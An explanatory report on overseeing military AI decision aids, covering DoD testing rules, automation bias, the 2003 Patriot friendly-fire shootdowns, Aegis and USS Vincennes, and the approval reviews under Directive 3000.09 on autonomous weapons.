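# Oversight of Military AI Development and Training Service Members to Question AI Recommendations

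## What military decision aids do and how people go wrong with them

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person information, a classification or a recommended action, which the person may accept or reject. Armed forces use these systems to identify objects in imagery, rank possible targets and propose plans, and they expect users to catch errors in the output. Whether users do so depends partly on how officials review and test the system during development and how instructors train commanders and operators to judge its output.

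Computerised decision aids date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), and the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees. Newer ones mostly use machine learning, in which developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it arrives at a workable procedure. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide the aids' possible outputs into descriptions, predictions and recommendations. A single system may produce all three.

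The simplest decision aids recognise objects. A model scans drone footage and marks a shape as an enemy armoured vehicle, and an analyst can look at the same frame and disagree.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical system that combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts from nearby civilians. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The system also generates plans. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft or other weapons platforms with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only what is already in the area. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, so the commander and a military lawyer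 have to weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

Some of these outputs are easier to check than others. An operator can in principle verify that a vehicle is a tank, and engineers can retrain the model if the identification was wrong. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that plans are harder to check, because a plan that failed may still have been the best one available, and a plan that worked may have rested on a spurious correlation. Accuracy scores are therefore much more informative for software that identifies vehicles than for software that proposes a course of action or guesses at an enemy's intent.

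A decision aid also differs from an autonomous weapon in how its mistakes cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it. Blanchard and Bruun point out that the same mistake by a decision aid does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people using a system must comply with the law of war, and that the system cannot do so for them. The ICRC also accepts that well-designed aids may reduce harm to civilians.

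Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this picture overstates the human's role, because the software has shaped the choice before anyone sees it. They have a point, since an analyst can remove a bad entry from a list but cannot consider one that the software left out. Developers also settle some targeting questions, such as which general types of object count as targets, long before a unit receives the system, so oversight of those choices has to start during development.

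### Where an overseer can look

A system begins as a requirement, a statement of what the armed force wants it to do. An overseer can ask whether anybody could test that requirement. For example, a tester can check whether a system will "find nine in ten tanks in desert daylight, and mislabel at most one lorry in a hundred", but not whether it will "identify vehicles reliably". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for testers to help shape requirements and make sure they can lead to a workable test programme. The programme office, which manages the purchase, has the most influence at this point, and testers often arrive later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that early involvement of testers was largely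 missing from the policies that govern most US spending on weapons. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, records a replacement of the requirements process in January 2026, so the 2025 guidebook predates the current process.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The fourth is hidden from the developers, because they could otherwise tune the model to it, and its score would then be a poor guide to how it would perform on a new battlefield. This set must contain situations unlike those in the training data and allow for faulty inputs. The military's operational testers keep it, with help from an agent whom they and the programme office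 both trust.

An overseer should also ask where the training data came from. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that combat data is scarce and that enemy deception and sensor placement skew the data that exists.

Once a model is built, testers can measure its accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Precision is the share of the objects it flags as tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of real tanks that it flags. The distinction matters to civilians because a model with low precision flags lorries and buses as tanks, whereas one with low recall misses enemy vehicles. The guidebook gives several reasons why testing cannot be exhaustive, including that small changes in the input can alter a model's output and that its inner workings are often opaque. A vision model may have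 hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, most with no clear meaning. Testers therefore have to infer how a model will behave from a sample of its behaviour.

Military systems go through two kinds of testing. Developmental testing, which both contractors and the government carry out, gives engineers feedback on the design. Operational testing, which only the government carries out, tries the system in realistic conditions before full production. Different Pentagon offices oversee the two. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational testing and reports to Congress, and by law major programmes need DOT&E's approval for their operational test plans.

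Testing at this stage covers the users as well as the software. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, and whether they recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it in time. That is very close to measuring whether people will catch errors. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. A survey can show that a crew felt overworked, but to learn whether the crew would have stopped a wrong recommendation, testers have to give it wrong recommendations and count how many it stops.

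A larger gap in the manual is that it does not apply to generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and much plan-writing software, because test procedures for it are not yet mature. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense also ordered DOT&E, the office behind the manual, to drop every function that the law does not require and to cut civilian staff. A November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight in general, and DOT&E has promised in its report to overhaul test policy and manuals. The checks described here are therefore the rules as written, and their future strength is uncertain.

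Once a system is fielded, or issued to units, much of the responsibility moves to commanders. CSET recommends that they set when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a decision aid, that operators in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units recertify regularly and keep records of mishaps. A military lawyer can advise on an individual strike, as in the planning example above, or lawyers can review the whole system before anyone uses it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the whole-system review to be mandatory for decision aids, which the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover.

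The system and its inputs change after initial testing, as when engineers install a new version of the model, a new sensor supplies different images, or the enemy repaints its vehicles. The programme manager has to define in advance which changes require new tests. Testers are supposed to support monitoring that can detect drift in the incoming data, and a way to restore an earlier version. Auditors can be most useful here, because they can compare several years of test and monitoring records with what officials promised at the start. A legislature can demand those records and make funding conditional on them.

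### Too much reliance and too little

Some errors will reach the user no matter how thorough the tests are. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the best-known reason users fail to catch them: automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. This bias produces two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves than that the software was wrong. An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white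 trailer from a bright sky, and the driver was watching a film. A military analyst would make the same error by overlooking a school next to a target because no warning appeared.

Kahn and colleagues also point to causes outside the user's own thinking, in the design of the display and in the organisation, since the US Army and Navy ran similar air-defence automation under quite different training and rules.

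People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's advice even though it is right or more reliable than the alternative. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reviews one explanation, which is that people expect machines to be flawless. A single visible mistake then lowers their trust more than it should, and they come to underestimate an aid that is imperfect but good.

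In civilian experiments this second failing, rejecting correct advice, can be the more common one. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and the likelihood of rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted a person's initial judgement, people adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. But these results depend on people having first formed their own judgement, which an analyst who opens a ready-made list of targets may not have done. None of the ten tasks was military, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with West Point cadets, notes that little behavioural research exists on automation bias in armed forces.

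The aim is to avoid both failings through calibrated reliance, which means trusting a system as much as its accuracy in the given conditions justifies. A vehicle recogniser might deserve near-total trust over open desert at noon and very little in snow, so a general instruction to trust it more, or less, would be wrong in some conditions. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that surgeons, too, must understand what a system can and cannot do to rely on it appropriately.

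### Why a reliable system can hide its errors

In one respect, the problem gets worse as the software improves. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours come to underestimate the chance of any failure. Operators also lose skills when the machine does the work, so they may be less able to recognise an error when one occurs. Pfaff adopts the conclusion of the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

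*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment that qualifies this conclusion. People detected more of an automated aid's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Making a system worse to keep its users alert would therefore do more harm than good, and aids that are right less than about 70 to 75% of the time may leave people worse off than having no aid. The defensible version of the paradox is only that each error of a very reliable system is more likely to get past the user. Such a system also makes fewer errors, so the total that get past the user depends on both how many it makes and what share the user misses.

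### A worked example

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. If reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, they accept 50 wrong recommendations and reject 45 right ones.

The reviewers make 905 correct decisions (accepting 855 right recommendations and rejecting 50 wrong ones), only five more than if they had approved everything. The case for having reviewers is that the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. If a wrong approval kills a family and a wrong rejection means a second look tomorrow, halving the wrong approvals justifies many second looks. In air defence, where a wrong rejection can let a missile through, the balance of harms may be different.

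The table changes the system and the reviewers separately, and then together.

| Invented case | Right recommendations out of 1,000 | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones that pass | Right ones lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 |
| Better system | 950 | 50% | 5% | 25 | about 48 |
| Better system, reviewers approve everything | 950 | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 |
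| More suspicious reviewers | 900 | 80% | 21% | 20 | about 190 |
| More discerning reviewers | 900 | 80% | 5% | 20 | 45 |
| Better system and more discerning reviewers | 950 | 80% | 5% | 10 | about 48 |

Better development halves the number of wrong recommendations that get through if reviewers check as carefully as before. If they relax and approve everything, 50 get through, the same number as with the poorer system. The gain also disappears if the unit uses the better system to process twice as many targets, because 2,000 recommendations at the new accuracy include 100 wrong ones, and reviewers miss 50 of them.

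Even diligent reviewers have a reason to relax as a system improves, because fewer of their rejections turn out to be right. At the starting point, they reject 95 recommendations and are correct in about 50 of those cases. With the better system and the same skill, only about one rejection in three is justified. At 99% accuracy, it would be one in eleven. A lieutenant who learns from feedback that ten out of eleven objections were mistaken will probably stop objecting.

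The two rows on suspicious and discerning reviewers depend on a distinction from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and Berger and colleagues use it to separate two quantities. One is response bias, a person's general willingness to accept advice whatever its quality. The other is discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is

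d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a distance, in standard deviations, on the normal curve. The reviewers at the starting point accept 95% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.64. Suppose that a stern lecture on the dangers of AI makes them more suspicious without making them any better at spotting errors. To reject 80% of the wrong recommendations at the same d′, they must also reject about 21% of the right ones, or 190 instead of 45. More discerning reviewers have a d′ of about 2.49 and catch the same 80% at no extra cost.

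To tell these two groups apart, a training course has to count the good advice students reject as well as the errors they catch. Discrimination also looks hard to improve, since Berger and colleagues found no clear overall gain in the datasets where the AI explained its answers.

They propose changing the procedure instead. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides the cases where they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though it required a second person in 22 to 49% of cases. The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person decided against the AI only 47% of the time, whereas 80% of people kept their own correct answer under ordinary advice. In targeting,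 the procedure could therefore raise average accuracy while letting through more of the errors that an armed force most wants to stop.

The example also assumes that somebody eventually learns which recommendations were right. That is reasonable for vehicles in a photograph, but it may never happen for a plan of attack, and then nobody can measure the system's accuracy or the reviewers' skill. Real programmes have to divide their money and time between developers, testers and instructors without knowing most of these figures, so they have to estimate how much they can fix before fielding and how much the user must catch.

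## Patriot and Aegis: similar automation, different training

The US Army relied too much on crews to catch errors made by its Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen after their screens showed incoming missiles. The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system automates much of the same work, but the Navy gave its crews a larger part in the decisions. Even so, the deadlier accident involved Aegis, when the crew of USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people.

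Patriot and Aegis both follow rules that engineers wrote rather than relying on machine learning. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one from features such as location, speed and electronic emissions. An operator must authorise every launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after 2003. Patriot operates at lower altitudes than Safeguard, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely, and the first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. But in 1991, crews turned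 it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The experience convinced the Army that the automation worked, although congressional auditors found strong support for only about 9% of the reported interceptions, according to Boese in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

### Three incidents in eleven days

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry. The crew sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically,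 and got no reply. They fired in self-defence and killed the two men aboard the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

The crew could check little else. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. It also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. However, the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, a fault the two airmen did not know about, and might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

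The crew could have waited. The Tornado's flight path would then have changed, and the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained its crews to engage early. Firing was a commission error, but the rules allowed it. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

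On 24 March a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to the Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the lock as preparation to shoot. It remains unclear what the crew saw on their screen and how long they had to react. A radar lock alone does not prove that the software had marked the jet as a missile.

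Commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to its carrier from a mission over Iraq. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the battery below saw. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had travelled with that battery earlier in the war but relied on unnamed Army sources for the night itself. The screen showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery, and the battalion's command post confirmed the track. The crew had only seconds, and the interceptors launched before anyone opened another display that would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

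The missiles launched because an officer at the command post had ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. In that mode, the first launcher to become ready fired by itself, killing White.

According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command instead concluded that two batteries and the command post had each mistaken the jet for a missile, that their matching reports had made all of them more confident, and that the command post had then ordered the launch. Hawley holds that electromagnetic interference between radars had produced the original track with no object behind it, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 while searching for a missile that did not exist.

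The two accounts call for different fixes, because better rules for telling jets from missiles would not remove a track caused by interference. They also differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Riggs's sources say none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which would make the dispute hard to settle. In both accounts, the crews treated agreement between several screens as confirmation, even though the screens may all have shared the same error.

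About 100 miles to the south, another battery nearly shot down White's flight leader. Its screen had also relabeled an aircraft as a ballistic missile, and its officers had an order to launch. They waited, examined the flight data and held their fire. If Riggs's sources are right, this crew caught the same kind of error on the same night, with the same equipment, because it had more time and used it to check the data.

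### What went wrong in development

The software that misclassified the Tornado worked as programmed. Its criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The RAF's inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, as The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) noted, so any warning of one that a Patriot crew saw was false.

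Testers had found this kind of error years earlier. The US Joint Forces Command confirmed to Boese that Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and made simulated attacks on friendly forces in another in April 2002. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* reports that in one exercise a Patriot unit would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if it had been firing real missiles. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army did not fully correct the misclassifications in later software or cover them in operators' training or procedures. In the months before the invasion, a battery in Jordan was seeing false missile tracks, and an internal Army report quoted by Riggs found that nobody had told Patriot units in Kuwait.

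So more testing alone would not have saved the aircraft. The Army had the results and needed somebody with the authority to act on them, by holding back the software or warning the crews. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, made the same complaint about the encrypted form of IFF. Encrypted IFF had performed badly in many exercises before it did so in Iraq, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a lasting repair.

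The panel also found that air-defence systems could not reliably exchange and match their tracks. "A Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone," it wrote. The battery that shot down the Tornado was even more isolated because its radios had not arrived. That was a failure of deployment rather than design, but the designers had built a system that could launch without the wider air picture, and had paid little attention to whether a person could supply what the software lacked.

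The panel's most useful finding is that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attack. In Iraq, crews engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been wrong. These error rates are invented, but they show how training crews to place the same trust in the same software can be right for one war and lethal in another.

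### What the Army taught its crews

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement. Crews practised battle engagements much as they practised setting up the equipment, and qualified by completing the routine correctly. The board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

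After 1991 the Army also shortened crew training and used less experienced crews, in the mistaken belief that more automation requires less skill. Its assignment practices tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the batteries and at battalion command posts. The Times described the crew that fired on the Tornado as inexperienced, while the RAF's inquiry called it fully trained. Both may be right, because the training had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq and had not focused on recognising false alarms.

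Hawley is reluctant to blame the operators, who did what the Army had taught them to do. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case. Hawley thought this was unwarranted, and Central Command eventually announced that it would discipline nobody.

Training probably explains more of the F/A-18 incident than of the Tornado one. The crew facing the Tornado had no IFF response, no Mode 1 codes and a poor radio connection, so a more sceptical operator would have had a reason to wait but little else to go on. In the F/A-18 incident on 2 April, a display could have exposed the mistake, and the officer in charge apparently misunderstood the effect of a control setting. Drilling crews on checking an object's speed, and on what "ready" does in automatic mode, would have addressed both problems.

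### How the Navy ran Aegis

Aegis can do nearly everything Patriot can, including launching missiles without human input. Kahn and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's CSET, compare the two systems to show that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias.

An Aegis crew can identify each radar track by hand or switch on sets of instructions called doctrines. One doctrine sends IFF queries to everything in a chosen area, another assigns identities such as friend, unknown or hostile, and another clears weather and other clutter off the screen. The crew can activate these separately or together. For engagements, the Auto SM doctrine picks out threats but leaves the firing to a person, while Auto-Special fires unless a person intervenes.

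The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy preferred that people make the decisions. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors took part in identifying a track, and they could do so manually even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be faulty and told them to have as many aircraft as possible look at a contact that did not reply. It described combat-systems training as "never-ending".

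The difference in attitude is real, but the comparison is weaker evidence about training than it appears. Kahn and colleagues list certification among the choices that can build in bias, but they do not describe what Aegis sailors had to pass or how often they had to requalify, so their account does not show how much certification contributed. The designs also differ. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement. An Aegis crew can automate one task and keep control of another. Some of what looks like the effect of better Navy training may come from these more flexible controls.

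But the 1991 manual also says that if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor who followed that instruction would have treated the silent Tornado much as the Patriot crew did.

### USS Vincennes

The Navy's scepticism about machines did not prevent the worse accident. In 1988, during the Iran–Iraq War, USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian vessels when Iran Air Flight 655 took off and appeared on its radar. The crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down.

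Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. A climbing aircraft is less likely to be attacking, so the crew's error about altitude removed one of the best reasons to hold fire.

It is less clear what Kahn and colleagues mean by "identified". The identities they list for Aegis are friend, unknown and hostile, but not "civilian". The screen may have carried an explicit label, in which case the crew rejected correct advice. Or it may have shown only an altitude and an IFF code, from which somebody had to work out that this was an airliner. In that case the crew misread the data under stress, and a clearer display might have helped more than any lesson about trust. Kahn and colleagues present the case as harm from a bias against automation, but they also say that the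 crew did not seem to recognise the information, which sounds more like misreading.

The training manual that shows the Navy's caution appeared three years after the shootdown, so it cannot establish what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The Navy may have added some of that caution because of the accident.

Comparing the Aegis case with Patriot shows that moving decisions from software to people is not a simple remedy, because it protects against software errors but exposes everyone to human ones. The comparison cannot establish which service's policy was safer overall, because it covers only one Navy shootdown and two Army shootdowns, with no count of the mistakes each service's crews caught. It does support the narrower claim that crews need practice reading the display under pressure, whether their service relies more on software or on people.

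### What the Army changed

Patriot crews lost trust in the system almost at once. According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death the same battery saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen and had lost contact with its command post. It had the authority to shoot but did not, because its officers no longer believed the display. They were probably right, since the sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft, but a crew that no longer believes its display will also fail to shoot at real missiles.

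The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

Other changes were technical. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios that connected battalions with higher headquarters, and software that was better at identifying and classifying objects. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. This gives crews the control they had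 tried to get by using standby, but an order to prepare the launchers is no longer also an order to fire.

Training proved harder to change. The Defense Science Board had asked for exercises with confusing scenarios and "unbriefed surprises", and the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team went further with a trial course based on deliberate practice, in which experts coached crews from an operational unit. The results were positive. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but largely ignored the teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. Hawley was defending his own proposal, but the director of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, independently reached a similar view after a later Patriot test, concluding that the system required more operator expertise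 than the Army's training standard provided.

Hawley reports that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which he calls perhaps the most important change. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in Iraq, particularly when events did not follow the script. The equipment changes therefore seem to have lasted better than the training reform.

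### From fixed rules to learned models

Advocates of tighter rules for military AI often cite Patriot, which runs an older kind of software, so they have to explain why it is relevant. ARI, an American group that wants Congress to legislate on military AI, argued in April 2026 that learned models are harder to oversee. Engineers can in principle trace why Patriot or Aegis produced a given output, but a learned model has no written rules to trace. Its accuracy can also fall without warning in unfamiliar conditions. For instance, a model trained on overhead images of Houston may do badly over Germany or Russia.

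That difference affects repairs most. The RAF's inquiry could read Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. A learned model may have no such rule to tighten. Developers would then have to retrain it, and the new version might fail in other situations. Operators are also worse off, because an instructor can teach a crew which flight profiles a fixed rule misclassifies but may not know what a learned model will misclassify.

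However, ARI somewhat overstates how easy the old systems were to understand. A system with fixed rules can also be baffling when it takes in data from several interfering radars. Before the invasion, a trainer from Patriot's manufacturer could not reproduce the false tracks for training. Hawley and Central Command still disagreed about the cause of White's death after long investigations.

The human problems carry over much better, since they do not depend on how the software reaches its answer. People lose vigilance when they watch a usually reliable system, and a high share of alarms are false when real targets are rare. Crews also cannot use test results they are never told about. Decision aids that rank targets or draft plans may allow more time for judgment than missile defense does, which should help if commanders do not spend that time on more targets.

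ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. In support, it says that the operator in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds. The RAF's inquiry, which had access to witness statements, put the time at about one minute, and the crew still fired. A minimum delay may be worth having, but the Tornado case is poor evidence for it, because lack of time was a smaller problem for that crew than lack of information and of a reason to doubt the screen.

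In the F/A-18 case, an operator who doubted the missile symbol could have used another display to look up the object's speed, which does not depend on the software's classification. An analyst who doubts a model's ranking of a building as a target may have no similarly independent information. Developers would have to provide it, for example by including the original images with their dates, and instructors would have to give analysts practice using it on cases where the model is wrong.

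## Reviews before development and before fielding: Directive 3000.09 and its limits

The Army knew from exercises that Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for missiles, but nobody used that knowledge to hold the system back. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) lets senior officials hold back certain newer autonomous weapons. Three officials must approve these weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Software that recommends targets to an officer does not need their approval, even when it leads to the same strike.

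The directive, which the department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, has never banned autonomous weapons. Before the revision, the think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The standard is instead that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quoted in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), says a commander can meet this standard by studying the situation and launching a weapon that then finds its own target. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate" has no clear definition.

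Some of the 2023 rules described here may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

### Which weapons need approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but choosing a model of tank and letting the weapon find examples does not count as selecting a target.

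Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. So are some autonomous ones:

- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend a manned base, ship or vehicle against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided they aim at equipment rather than people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

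A new air-defence system that worked like Patriot would probably fall under the exemption for defending bases. That preserves the speed missile defence needs, but it also means the type of system that killed three airmen in 2003 could reach units today without senior review. The directive's rules on testing, displays and training would still apply.

### A drone that selects its own targets

Suppose the Air Force wants a drone that circles over desert, finds air-defence radars and dives on them without human approval. The drone is autonomous because a commander chooses the area and the type of radar but not the individual radar. None of the exemptions applies, because the drone is built to attack rather than defend.

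The Air Force has to request approval before formal development. This stage begins at a fixed milestone for major programmes and after a preliminary design review for others, so engineers can do much of their early research before anyone senior has to review it. The approvers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer. A working group with members from the department's legal, purchasing, AI and testing offices helps them. DOT&E has a member in the group but is not an approver.

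At this point the officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that the design allows for human judgement, which for this drone might mean letting the commander set the search's boundaries, its duration and the types of radar to look for. If the drone cannot finish within the limits the commander intended, it must break off or ask for instructions. The designers must also have accounted for the risk to other objects, such as a weather radar at a civilian airport. The officials check that the plans include realistic tests, with a standard that reflects how much harm a mistaken attack could do, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

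The second approval comes when the drone is ready for units. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees purchasing, now takes the place of the research under secretary. Plans are no longer enough:

- Testers must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including attempts by an enemy to fool it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behaviour.
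- Trained operators must find the display easy to understand. It has to show the system's status and give clear steps for switching functions on and off.
- Operators and commanders must have training, which they actually use, on what the drone's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions.
- Someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings, the incoming data and the way units use the drone.
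- Lawyers must have finished their review.

Several of these conditions address what went wrong with Patriot, including the confusing "ready" setting and rote training. A conscientious reviewer in 2002 could have objected to either problem.

But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" in a weapon and "adequate" training without setting a maximum error rate or the share of faults that operators must notice. Reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and the officials decide what is acceptable. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, which is easier than showing that they can recognise a wrong identification. Depending on how strict it is, a review panel could require operators to demonstrate that skill before fielding or accept a course attendance list as evidence of training.

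If the Air Force later wants the drone to hunt lorries or work over a city, it needs both approvals again, because the targets or surroundings differ substantially from those the officials approved. A substantial change to the algorithms also requires new approvals. This rule is harder to apply to a learned model, since a small amount of retraining can change its behaviour in ways nobody notices without new tests. The directive partly addresses this by requiring tests after software changes, even those too small to require a new review.

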